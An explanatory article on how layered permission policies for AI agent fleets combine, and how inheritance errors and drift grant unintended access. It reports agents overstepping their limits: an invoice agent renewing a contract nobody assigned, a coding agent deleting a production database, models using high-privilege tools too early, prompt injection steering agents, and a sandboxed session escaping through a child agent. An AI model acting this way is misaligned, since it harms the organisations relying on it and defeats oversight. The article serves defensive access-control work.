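# Configuration drift and inheritance errors in per-agent security policies

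## Agents, permissions and layers of policy

Organisations that run many AI agents usually set permissions in layers instead of writing a separate security policy for each agent. The layers are a default for every agent, settings for each customer or department, and exceptions for single agents. An agent's permissions depend on all the layers together, and the result can differ from what anyone wanted. One cause is an inheritance error, in which a rule passes from one layer or agent to another when it should not, or fails to pass when it should. Another is configuration drift, in which the permissions in force move further over time from those that people declared or intended.

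OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, describes an agent that processes invoices. When the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, it tries to renew it so that invoices can keep moving. The settings may well permit both the vendor and the amount, so a reviewer checking either setting would find nothing wrong. But the renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked a manager. Conventional payment software would have stopped because renewals lie outside its rules.

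### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose each step toward a goal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber security agencies, lists the components around the model as tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. People typically supply only the goal, such as keeping a server running with little downtime.

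A model on its own produces text, and it affects other systems through tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how these work. The surrounding software, called the host, gives the model definitions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The host executes the request and returns the result, which may influence the next step. Tools range from harmless calendar lookups to ones that move money or run code.

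The host handles the model's request before it is executed and can refuse it, as can the service behind the tool. An agent can therefore be connected to a tool without having permission to use it, a distinction Zhou and Zhang (2026) draw explicitly in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Deployments often blur this distinction. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

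### How a system decides a request

An access request has four parts. The documentation for Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, lists them in one question: "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?" The principal is the person, service or agent making the request, whose identity the system has already checked. For an invoice agent, the action might be "pay" and the resource a particular supplier's account. The context is any other information relevant to the decision, such as the time of day or the requesting machine's network address. An authorization engine compares the request with the rules in the policy and returns "allow" or "deny".

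An allow list specifies what a principal may do, and a deny list specifies what it may not. Many requests match neither list, and a system with default deny refuses them. In Cedar, an empty policy refuses everything. *aiAuthZ* (2026) presents an authorization system for agents, which ships with a setting that refuses any tool the policy does not mention. The choice of default matters most when tools change. OpenAI warns that a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in an update. Default deny blocks that new action until somebody permits it, whereas a system with only a deny list allows it until somebody adds it to the list.

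A request can thus be refused in two ways. Cedar's documentation calls it an implicit deny when no rule allows the request, and an explicit deny when a rule forbids it. Within a single list, both have the same effect. When several lists apply to one agent, the effects can differ, because an allow rule in another list may override an implicit deny but may be unable to override an explicit one.

Under the principle of least privilege, a principal should hold only the permissions its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and explains that companies settled for roles, each a bundle of permissions for a whole job, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. The paper argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as machine-readable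 text, from which software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, so the authority a system estimates for a task can be too narrow or too broad. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. The user asked for the same report either way.

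Where access rules are stored also affects how easily people can check them. Many applications write access checks into their own code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a to-do-list application whose check consists of four nested conditions. A programmer could easily drop a "not" and change who gets access, and an auditor would have to read the program to notice. The alternative is policy as code, which keeps access rules in separate, machine-readable text that people can version and test, and that other programs can analyse.

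### Effective permissions and intended access

Two sets make the phrase "more than anyone intended" precise. Let R be the set of all access requests that could arise. Then define:

- E, the effective permissions: the requests in R that the system will allow once it has combined all the layers.
- I, the intended access: the requests in R that the responsible people want allowed, whether or not anyone has written them down.

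The set E − I contains the unintended permissions, which are the requests in E but not in I. The set I − E contains the requests that the system wrongly blocks. A policy is exactly right when both sets are empty.

One of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples of an overly broad permission is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it should read only the requesting user's. Suppose Ana, one of a company's 500 employees, makes the request. Counting one request per calendar, E contains 500 requests and I contains one, so E − I contains the other 499. I − E is empty, so Ana gets her answer and sees no sign of a fault.

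The two kinds of error are therefore discovered differently. When access is wrongly blocked, a task fails and someone complains, but an unintended permission may cause no trouble for months because E includes requests that no agent has yet made. A clean activity log shows only that the agent has not used the extra permission. This is why Zhou and Zhang want evaluations to cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour that testers observe.

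The sets can separate two actions only if their requests differ. In the subscription case, the payment system may receive a request from an invoice agent to pay a permitted vendor a permitted amount. If the context does not record the task, paying an approved invoice and buying a renewal can produce identical requests, and no rule can allow one and refuse the other. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments, which gives the system the missing information.

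Sequences of requests pose a related problem. Microsoft's security guidance for agents describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent correlate data across systems and take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. Each request may belong to I even though the people who approved the individual permissions would reject the full sequence. Because E and I are sets of single requests, they do not capture this problem, but they do capture the more basic fault of a single request that the system allows and should not.

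### Why excess permissions matter more for agents

Employees often have more access than they need, and companies tolerate it. Excess access is riskier with agents, partly because they act too quickly for a human supervisor to step in. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that in April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all backups of PocketOS, a software company serving car-rental firms. Notebookcheck reports that the agent used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but allowed any operation.

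In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that an agent will process, such as an email, and the model follows them as though its user had given them. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, because the attacker has no permissions in the system and uses the agent's instead. Permission to read an inbox therefore also gives strangers a way to steer the agent. Anyone who can get text in front of the agent can target any member of E − I.

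Excess permissions cause trouble even without an attacker. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 test scenarios, each with a task and six simulated tools, any one of which could complete it. Three tools had lower privileges and three had more than the task needed. In one scenario, an agent could change an employee's manager through the ordinary personnel system or by rewriting every corporate directory with master credentials. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, while the three best did so in under 10%. Errors made this more common; GPT-5.2, for example, chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

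Telling models how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with a privilege label on every tool. The labels cut premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, which halved the rate. Even with an added instruction to prefer least privilege, the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without any high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. Newer models may do better, since both experiments tested models that their makers have since replaced. But labels and instructions only influence which tool a model chooses, while removing a permission prevents the model from using the tool at all.

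It is harder to establish how often agents exceed their remit in practice. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA. The figure shows that the experience is common among enterprises, but it does not distinguish agents that used an unintended permission from agents that misused an intended one.

### Why organisations use layers

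A fleet is all the agents that one organisation or platform runs under shared policies, and fleets are becoming large. *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Cisco built a personal agent for each of its 90,000 employees, supported by more than 800 specialised subagents. It also cites a forecast by the analyst firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run over 150,000 agents within two years. Cisco's personal agents alone would already require 450,000 separate yes-or-no permission decisions if each agent had only five possible actions, before anyone considered resources or context.

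Organisations write rules once and let many agents inherit them, because nobody can write and maintain a separate set for every agent by hand. A policy layer is one set of access rules that applies at one level. A global default applies to every agent unless another layer changes it. A tenant is a customer, department or organisation with its own settings on a shared platform, and its layer covers its own agents. A per-agent override adds to, narrows or replaces what a single agent inherits. Layers also let teams divide the work, so a central security team can maintain the default while the finance department decides who may make payments.

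Real products follow this pattern, with variations. *aiAuthZ* has a built-in default, a workspace policy and a user policy. Anthropic documents five levels of settings for its coding agent Claude Code, from rules that an organisation enforces on every machine down to a user's personal file. The drawback is that no single file shows what an agent may do.

### Three files for one agent

In an invented example, a company runs an agent called invoice-bot in its finance department. The agent can request five actions: read a document, search the company's records, send a message to an outside address, pay a supplier, and exec (run a program on a company server). The principal is always invoice-bot and the example ignores resources and context, so requests differ only in their action.

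The security team wrote the global layer. It allows read, search and send, which most agents need, and denies exec because the team considers running programs dangerous. The finance department wrote the tenant layer. Its agents handle payments and confidential accounts, so the layer allows read, search and pay but denies send. The developer of invoice-bot wrote the agent's own layer, which allows read, pay and exec and denies nothing. The developer added exec for a small script that converts scanned invoices into text.

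| | read | search | send | pay | exec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global layer | allow | allow | allow | no rule | deny |
| Tenant layer | allow | allow | deny | allow | no rule |
| invoice-bot layer | allow | no rule | no rule | allow | allow |
| Company's intention | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The intended access is I = {read, search, pay}. Each line was written for a sensible reason, and a reviewer who saw only one file would probably approve that file. But the files alone do not determine the effective permissions E. Read is the only permission that all three layers allow. For search and pay, one layer has no rule, and it is not obvious whether a missing rule should count as a denial. For send and exec, one layer allows what another denies. To determine E, the system needs a combining rule, which turns the results from several layers into one decision to allow or deny.

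## How several policy layers combine into one decision

A combining rule has to handle both missing and conflicting rules. In *Access Control via Belnap Logic*, Bruns and Huth distinguish the two by giving a policy four possible answers to a request: grant, deny, conflict and unspecified. Pooling the three files for invoice-bot yields a grant for read, search and pay, and a conflict for send and exec. A running system has to turn those answers into "allow" or "deny", and products do this differently.

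### Four combining rules

Layer 1 is the global layer and layer n is the agent's own, with higher numbers nearer to the agent. Let Aᵢ be the set of actions that layer i allows and Dᵢ the set it denies. No layer both allows and denies the same action. Let D be the set of actions that at least one layer denies. For invoice-bot, n = 3 and D = {send, exec}.

- Intersection: every layer must allow the action and no layer may deny it. E = (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) − D.
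- Union: at least one layer must allow the action and no layer may deny it. E = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) − D.
- Nearest mention: the nearest layer that has a rule for the action determines the answer. Start with E₀ = ∅, compute Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ − Dₖ) ∪ Aₖ for each layer in turn, and take E = Eₙ.
- Replacement: the nearest layer that has any lists at all replaces everything above it. E = Aₘ − Dₘ, where m is the number of that layer.

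Read is the only action on all three of invoice-bot's allow lists, so intersection gives {read}. Union collects all five actions and then removes send and exec, leaving {read, search, pay}. Nearest mention produces {read, search, send} after the global layer, {read, search, pay} after the finance department's layer, and {read, search, pay, exec} after the developer's layer. Replacement ignores the global and finance files.

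| Combining rule | Effective permissions | Unintended | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | read | none | search, pay |
| Union | read, search, pay | none | none |
| Nearest mention | read, search, pay, exec | exec | none |
| Replacement | read, pay, exec | exec | search |

The three files produce the policy the company intended only when they are combined under the union rule. Someone who reads every line but assumes the wrong rule will still misjudge what the agent is allowed to do.

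Union worked well here partly by luck, because the security team happened to write an explicit deny for exec. If the team had left that cell blank and relied on default deny, the developer's allow would have stood and union would have given {read, search, pay, exec}. If security and finance had instead agreed that converting scanned invoices justified running programs, the intended access would have included exec, and only nearest mention, of the four rules, would have produced it.

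Whatever the files contain, nearest mention permits at least as much as each of the other three rules. If an action passes under intersection or union, at least one layer allows it and none denies it, so its nearest mention must be an allow. If an action passes under replacement, the nearest layer with any rules allows it, and that allow is also its nearest mention. Intersection always permits the least, because an action that every layer allows and none denies also passes under the other rules. Either union or replacement can permit more than the other, since replacement discards both inherited allows and inherited denies.

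### Layers that can only restrict

A central security team may want a guarantee that no later policy layer can grant permissions the team has not allowed. A system has the restrict-only property if adding a layer never adds a permission. Formally, if Eₖ is the set of effective permissions after layer k, then Eₖ ⊆ Eⱼ whenever k ≥ j.

When layers combine by intersection, no later layer can add an action that an earlier layer excluded, so Eₖ ⊆ Eⱼ whenever k ≥ j. The global layer gives E₁ = A₁ − D₁, and each further layer gives Eₖ₊₁ = (Eₖ ∩ Aₖ₊₁) − Dₖ₊₁. The proof is by induction on k for a fixed j. When k = j, the two sets are identical. If Eₖ ⊆ Eⱼ, then Eₖ₊₁ ⊆ Eₖ ⊆ Eⱼ, because neither taking an intersection nor removing denied actions can add a member to Eₖ.

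An action missing after any layer therefore stays missing. For invoice-bot, the set of allowed actions shrinks from {read, search, send} to {read, search} to {read}. Even in a fleet as large as Cisco's, the security team can read its own short file and know that no agent in the company can run programs, however many layers departments and developers add.

The drawback is that somebody must make every legitimate exception at the top. Invoice-bot cannot pay suppliers because the global file has no rule for `pay`, and neither the finance department nor the developer can fix that. The security team has to add `pay` to the global list for one department. If the company has 40 departments, the other 39 must now keep `pay` out of their own layers. If the product treats a missing list as no further restriction, all agents in any department without a list gain `pay`. A team that grants many such requests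 may end up with a global list that restricts very little.

Union offers a weaker guarantee. A deny in any layer is final, since the formula removes everything in D, but the absence of a rule in the global file does not stop another layer from allowing a tool. Under nearest mention and replacement, the security team cannot rely on either a deny or a missing rule to block a tool. The developer's single allow for exec overrides the team's explicit deny.

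Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, proposed comparing policy languages by formal properties to assess how easily people can reason about their policies. These properties concern what happens when a request carries more information, when a policy grows, and when someone splits a policy into parts. Splitting matters most to a reviewer who has only one of three files. Under intersection, any single file can show that the agent lacks an action, but under union a file can show this only with an explicit deny. Under nearest mention, the agent's own file determines the result only for the actions it mentions. Replacement is the easiest to review one agent at a time, because the agent's own file, if it has one, determines the result for every action and the central team's file has no effect on that agent.

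### Ceilings and grants

Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoids choosing between union and intersection by giving its layers different jobs. Some policies grant access. Others are ceilings, which limit what the grants can achieve and grant nothing themselves. If G is the union of everything the grants allow and C₁ to Cₘ are the ceilings, then

E = (G ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₘ) − D.

Suppose the invented company turns its global file into a ceiling of {read, search, send, pay} and keeps the other two files as grants. Together the grants allow {read, search, pay, exec}. The ceiling removes exec, and would do so even without a deny rule, which leaves the intended access of {read, search, pay}. The other 39 departments still can't use pay until somebody grants it there, even though the ceiling includes it.

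In AWS, an identity-based policy grants access to a user or a role, which is an identity that people and programs can take on. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* defines a permissions boundary as the maximum that an identity-based policy can grant to one user or role. Service control policies set a maximum for whole accounts in an organisation. According to Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a practitioner's guide, AWS introduced resource control policies in November 2024 to limit access to resources such as stored files, whoever makes the request. If the resource has no policy of its own, AWS says that a user in such an organisation has only the permissions that the user's own policies, the service control policies and the resource control policy all allow.

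A grant that exceeds a ceiling has no effect, but it stays in its file. AWS warns that removing a permissions boundary may increase what a user can do. At the invented company, the developer's allow for exec is still in invoice-bot's file. If the security team later raises the ceiling so that another agent can run programs, invoice-bot will be able to run them too, even though nobody has changed its file.

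AWS's ceilings also have gaps. Service control policies do not affect the management account, which administers the organisation. A permissions boundary can fail to limit a resource-based policy, which is attached to a resource instead of a user. According to AWS, for most resources, an allow in either the identity-based or the resource-based policy is enough within one account, while a request from one account to another needs permission from both. If the resource-based policy grants access directly to the requesting user or session, AWS ignores an implicit deny in the boundary, where the action is merely left off the list of allowed actions. An explicit deny still blocks the request, so a team that wants a boundary to hold in every case has to explicitly deny the actions it forbids.

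### OpenClaw's mixture of rules

OpenClaw is software for running several agents behind one gateway, each with its own tools and its own sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment, here usually a container, that limits what a program can reach on the machine. OpenClaw's *Multi-agent sandbox and tools* documents eight steps that filter the tools available to an agent, in this order:

1. The tool profile, a named starting set such as "coding" or "messaging".
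2. The tool profile for the provider of the model that the agent uses.
3. The global allow and deny lists.
4. The global lists for that provider.
5. The agent's own allow and deny lists.
6. The agent's own lists for that provider.
7. The list of tools for sandboxed runs.
8. The list for subagents, where one agent has started another.

Each step can remove tools but cannot restore a tool that an earlier step denied. This is the intersection rule, so the proof above applies. As a side effect of the three provider steps, switching an agent to another company's model, or even to another model from the same company, may change its permissions.

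The property holds from step to step but not from the global layer to the agent's layer. An agent's own tool profile replaces the global profile, and its own sandbox tool list replaces the global one. All later steps subtract from the profile, so replacing it can widen the final result. For example, if the global profile is "messaging" and a developer gives one agent the "coding" profile, that agent can gain tools that the global profile didn't include. The only global restrictions that still apply to it are the allow and deny lists. An administrator who wants to keep a tool away from every agent should put it on the global deny list rather than rely on the profile.

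An agent's own sandbox setting overrides the global one, so an agent can have its sandbox switched off even when the global setting puts every agent in one. The agent's tool list may stay the same, but a tool that runs programs now runs them directly on the host machine. OpenClaw's documentation gives the example of a personal assistant that runs without a sandbox alongside a family bot confined to a container. This setup is reasonable for the machine's owner, but someone who knows that agents can only narrow the global tool lists might well expect sandbox settings to follow the same rule.

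One of the documentation's examples seems to contradict the rule that an allow list can only narrow an agent's tools. It gives a support agent the messaging profile and an allow list containing only Slack, and describes the result as messaging tools plus Slack. Under the rule, the agent should have Slack at most. Either the example is loosely worded or this allow list adds to the profile, and an administrator would have to test the agent to find out which.

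When an explicit allow list leaves an agent with no tools, a common failure when policy layers are intersected, OpenClaw stops before sending the prompt to the model and shows the administrator an error. It shows no such error when an agent has too much access. According to the documentation, an agent without the file-writing tools can still write files if it has exec, because a shell command can do the same work. The agent can therefore do what the deny list was meant to prevent even when every layer combines correctly.

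### Coding agents

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both divide their settings among an organisation, a project and a user. In Claude Code, the organisation's managed settings have the highest priority, followed by command-line options, the user's private file for the project, the project's shared file and the user's general file. For a setting with a single value, such as the default model, Claude Code normally uses the value from the highest-priority level that sets it. According to Anthropic, it instead merges lists such as the permitted tool uses, so a file can add entries but cannot remove another file's.

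Permission rules in Claude Code follow the union rule, with a third outcome between allow and deny. The software checks deny rules first, then rules that ask a person for approval, then allow rules, and applies the first match regardless of how specific each rule is. In Anthropic's example, a rule denying every command that starts with "aws" also blocks a harmless listing command that another rule allows by name. For many actions with no rule, Claude Code's manual mode asks the user. If the user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the software saves a new allow rule in the private project file. Actions outside the organisation's allow list can therefore run without approval, unless the organisation turns on a setting that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from everywhere else.

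The same product also uses replacement one level up. An organisation can deliver managed settings through Anthropic's web console, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that if several of these reach one machine, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting. It ignores the rest, apart from a few settings that it reads from every source, and shows no warning. An administrator who sets only a default model in the console can therefore disable a long deny list that colleagues deliver through device management. Running a status command lists the skipped sources.

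Organisations can merge the sources instead. Claude Code then combines the lists and applies the strictest value of each security lock, but it takes certain allow lists, such as the list of permitted models, entirely from the highest-priority source. Merging also brings in allow rules from the lower sources, so Anthropic advises it only where administrators control all of them.

Codex keeps the organisation's limits separate from ordinary preferences. For preferences, OpenAI's *Config basics* generally gives more specific sources priority, in this order: the command line, a named profile, the project's files (starting with the one closest to the working directory), the user's file, the system file and the built-in defaults. Codex ignores the project's files unless the user has marked the project as trusted, so downloading a repository does not by itself change the agent's settings.

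A separate set of requirements can restrict which sandbox modes a user may select and how often Codex must ask for approval. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex falls back to a permitted value and notifies the user. Requirements can also contain rules for commands, but these rules may only forbid a command or require approval for it, not explicitly allow it. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the most restrictive decision.

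OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes these requirements from managed defaults, which set the starting values for each run but can be changed by users during a session. The names are easy to confuse, and if an administrator turns off network access only in the managed defaults, expecting this to bind users, they can turn it back on and gain access that the organisation did not intend.

Codex's requirements combine differently depending on where they come from. A lower-ranked delivery channel can fill in a field that a higher-ranked one leaves unset, but one user group cannot fill in fields for another. OpenAI gives the example of a user in two groups, one that requires a read-only sandbox and one that requires a particular approval policy. Codex applies only the requirements of the first matching group, in this case the read-only one, so the approval requirement does not apply to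 this user. If Codex has no valid saved copy of the limits from OpenAI's cloud service and cannot fetch a new one, it continues without them.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup*, reports that a person with several roles in a workspace gets the most permissive access to Codex's features that any of those roles gives. Adding a role can therefore only widen that access. Command rules in the requirements have the opposite effect, since adding one can only narrow what Codex may do for that person.

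Settings with the same name can behave differently in different products. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has managed lists called permissions.allow and permissions.deny, the same names Claude Code uses. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* states that when these lists come from several sources, VS Code combines them in the most restrictive way. Claude Code instead adds the allow lists together. VS Code also ranks device-management settings above settings from a server, while Claude Code does the reverse. An organisation that copies one policy into both products could therefore get different effective permissions in each.

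### Several tenants at the same level

Rules that let the nearest or highest layer decide give no answer when a person belongs to two tenants at the same level. This can happen in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that includes agents, when a developer holds licences from two organisations in the same enterprise (GitHub's term for the account above organisations) and the enterprise has let each organisation choose its own policy.

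For most features, GitHub applies the least restrictive policy. If a developer belongs to two organisations and either one enables a feature, the developer has it everywhere, including in the organisation that disabled it. This rule covers Copilot's cloud agent, its command-line tool and its connections to outside tools. GitHub applies the most restrictive policy to a few features it considers more sensitive, such as access to usage metrics and suggestions that match public code. An organisation's administrator who has switched off the cloud agent therefore cannot tell from that setting whether any member still has it.

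The rule reverses when a developer has licences from two separate enterprises, in which case the most restrictive policy almost always applies, according to GitHub. This makes some sense, because organisations in one enterprise share an owner who could have set a single policy for all of them, while separate enterprises have no such owner. But an administrator has to know whether two organisations belong to the same enterprise before predicting what a member of both can do.

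The effect of leaving a Copilot policy unconfigured at the enterprise level has changed. In November 2025 GitHub (2025) fixed a fault that had sometimes let organisations enable a feature when the enterprise had not configured its policy. After the fix, such features defaulted to disabled. GitHub kept existing "enabled" settings to avoid disrupting work, so two organisations under the same enterprise policy could differ because one had enabled the feature before the fix. By October 2026 enterprises could choose the default for AI models, and GitHub planned to extend this to generally available features. If an enterprise sets that default to "enabled", models without a configured policy are allowed.

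### How well people handle conflicting rules

With so many rules for combining policies in use, a designer might prefer not to build one in. In *Flexible support for multiple access control policies*, Jajodia, Samarati and colleagues (2001) objected that existing authorization systems each enforce one specific policy, usually default deny, although many others are possible in theory. Their research group had already developed a framework that leaves the choice open. In *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) list the options in an early version of that framework: the more specific rule, denies or allows can take precedence, or the system can treat any conflict as an error that somebody must fix beforehand.

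Treating conflicts as errors would have helped with invoice-bot, because the security team and the developer would have had to settle their disagreement over exec before the agent ran. But it would also have flagged send, where the finance department had deliberately narrowed a global permission. In a large fleet, where lower layers are often meant to narrow permissions, administrators might face a long list of such harmless conflicts.

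In *More than skin deep* (2011), Reeder's team then tested which method leads people to write policies correctly. The 54 participants were students in technical subjects who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant in charge of a music department's file server, with about 500 users and groups and about 500 files and folders, and had to give a named person access to certain files or take it away. In about ten minutes of training, participants learned that the combined effect of several rules could differ from what any one rule stated, but the experimenter did not explain exactly how rules combined. The study therefore measured whether participants reached the right final permissions, and only indirectly whether they could predict them.

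The study had three groups of 18 participants. The first used the standard Windows interface and the Windows method, in which a deny for a group beats an allow for one of its members, but a rule for a file beats a rule for the folder containing it. The second used the same method with a coloured grid that displayed the effective permissions directly. The third used the grid with the researchers' own method, in which the more specific rule wins and a deny wins only when neither rule is more specific. When a group's rule conflicts with a member's, the Windows method resembles the union rule and the researchers' method resembles nearest mention.

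The researchers analysed six tasks, balanced so that neither method had an overall advantage. The table gives the share of participants who completed each task correctly.

| Task | Goal | Grid, specific rule wins | Grid, Windows method | Windows interface and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | keep access | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | remove access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | remove access | 94% | 39% | 0% |
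| Adria | give access | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana | give access | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | give access | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

The combining method mattered more than the display. Showing effective permissions in a grid raised overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and changing the method raised it by another 29. The task about Jana shows why. She belonged to one group that was allowed access to a file and another that was denied it, and under both methods the deny prevailed at first. Under the method where the more specific rule wins, participants could add an allow rule for Jana. Under the Windows method that rule had no effect, so they had to remove her from a group or change the rule for everyone in it. Many participants using the Windows interface added the allow rule and assumed they had finished. On this task the grid did worse than the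 ordinary interface when both used the Windows method, so seeing the effective permissions did not help people who could not change them directly.

Overall accuracy, however, doesn't reflect the different consequences of each mistake. When a participant failed with Jana, she remained locked out and would presumably complain again. When a participant failed with Kent, a teaching assistant whom the instructor had demoted to student, he kept gradebook access he was supposed to lose, and nobody had a reason to report it. Where the specific rule wins, his old personal permission survived the move into the student group unless the participant noticed and removed it. Half the participants failed this task under that rule, compared with 12% and 22% under the Windows method.

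The Windows method had a silent failure too, in a task that asked participants to remove Lance's access to an administrative folder. A group rule for one file in the folder overrode the rule that denied him the folder, and none of the 18 participants using the ordinary Windows interface completed the task correctly. The researchers' method treated this as a conflict in which neither rule was more specific, so it denied access by default, and 94% of the participants using it succeeded.

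Reeder's team acknowledged that they had no data on how often real administrators face each kind of task, so the 70.4% does not predict accuracy in practice. Professional administrators may also do better than students with ten minutes of training. But the students knew they were being tested on permissions, could see the rules, and did not have to remember why somebody had written a rule months earlier. An administrator of agents may have to remember those reasons for rules in three or more layers, with several combining rules in effect at once.

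## Inheritance errors: when a layer passes on too much or too little

An inheritance error occurs when a rule does not reach an agent its author intended it for, or reaches one its author did not. Such an error can cause an administrator to misjudge an agent's permissions, even if the administrator knows every rule in every layer and how the layers combine. The rule may come from a higher policy layer, from an agent that starts a second agent, or from a template that an organisation uses to create many agents. Below, the parent is the source of the rule, and the child is the agent that should receive it.

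A child agent can do more than anyone intended if it inherits a grant it shouldn't or fails to inherit a restriction it should. The opposite errors keep it from doing its job. Most documented cases involve excess access, perhaps because people quickly notice a blocked agent and fix its settings without publishing anything.

### Typing mistakes, bugs and drift

If the security team means to deny exec but types "exce", every agent correctly inherits a faulty rule. Anyone can find the fault by comparing that line with the team's intention. That comparison may not reveal an inheritance error, which can occur even when every line is written as its author intended.

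A misspelled parent is a borderline inheritance error. If invoice-bot's file gives its department as "finnance", the agent receives none of the finance department's rules. Under the union rule, it gains the send permission because the global layer allows send and the department's deny is not inherited. The cause is a typo, but each access rule is correct, so a reviewer who checks the rules one by one will find nothing wrong. Classing this as an inheritance error is more useful because a reviewer has to check the link between the layers to find it.

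Many inheritance errors are software bugs, meaning behaviour that departs from what a product's makers designed or documented, but some occur in products that work as described. For example, Claude Code can ignore a whole deny list because a higher-ranked source contains one unrelated setting, and Anthropic documents this behaviour. A case in OpenClaw is borderline. A sandboxed agent could start another agent that ran under its own looser sandbox setting. This arguably followed the documentation, which lets an agent's own setting override the global one, but the maintainers treated it as a vulnerability and changed it.

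Configuration drift develops over time, whereas an inheritance error can exist from the moment somebody creates an agent. Drift begins when people edit rules, tools gain functions or agents change their own settings. The hardest case to classify is a setting, found in Microsoft's identity system for agents, that passes all of a parent's present and future grants to its child. The child's permissions then grow whenever an administrator adds a grant to the parent, even though nobody edits the setting. This growth is drift, but it comes from an inheritance rule chosen at the start, and changing that rule stops it.

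### A restriction that does not reach the child

The confined family bot and the unsandboxed personal assistant in OpenClaw's documentation can safely share a machine only while they stay separate. But OpenClaw lets a session under one agent start a child session under another, and until March 2026 it did not require the child to be as confined as its parent. GitLab's *GHSA-p7gr-f84w-hqg5* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, records that a sandboxed session could therefore create a child under an agent whose sandbox was off.

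Each agent's file could be correct on its own. The effective permissions E of a single agent do not reveal the fault either, because they cover only the requests that the agent makes itself. A fuller measure is the agent's reach, which adds the permissions of every agent it can start or direct:

reach(a) = E(a) ∪ E(b₁) ∪ E(b₂) ∪ …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are the agents that a can start or direct, including through other agents. If the family bot may start the personal assistant, its reach includes running programs on the host machine, although its own permissions stop at the container. A sandbox confines an agent's whole reach only if E(child) ⊆ E(parent) each time one agent starts another. This is the restrict-only property again, applied to agents instead of layers.

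OpenClaw 2026.3.1 enforces sandbox inheritance, so a sandboxed session can no longer use a child session to escape its confinement. GitLab lists every earlier version as affected and rates the flaw 5.8 out of 10, or medium severity.

The same repair would be harder to apply to tools. A sandbox is either on or off in this case, so the stricter setting is obvious, but two tool lists may not be comparable. If the parent can read and send while the child can read and pay, neither list contains the other. Requiring E(child) ⊆ E(parent) would leave the child able only to read, making a payment agent useless. Organisations often have one agent start another because the first lacks some ability. They can drop the subset rule and decide for each pair of agents whether one may start the other, provided they treat each such permission as a grant of everything the child can do.

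### Tools that arrive after the filter

The guarantee that OpenClaw's eight filtering steps never expand tool access holds only if every tool enters before the first step. According to OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software vulnerabilities, some tools entered after the last step.

OpenClaw filtered its core tools correctly, then appended bundled tools to the result. Some of the bundled tools came from sources that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Others came from sources that use the Language Server Protocol, through which a separate program supplies information about code.

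Let C be the core tools, B the bundled tools and P the tools the operator's policies permit. The agent should have received (C ∪ B) ∩ P, but it received (C ∩ P) ∪ B. The excess is B − P, which is every bundled tool the policies should have removed. For example, suppose C = {read, exec}, B = {find-code, edit-code} and P = {read, find-code}. The agent should have read and find-code, but it also gets edit-code. An operator could read all the lists, apply the documented order correctly and still be wrong about which tools the agent has.

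The fault affected only operators who had set up a bundled source and had a policy that should have removed one of that source's tools. OSV lists the fault's severity as 4.8, again medium.

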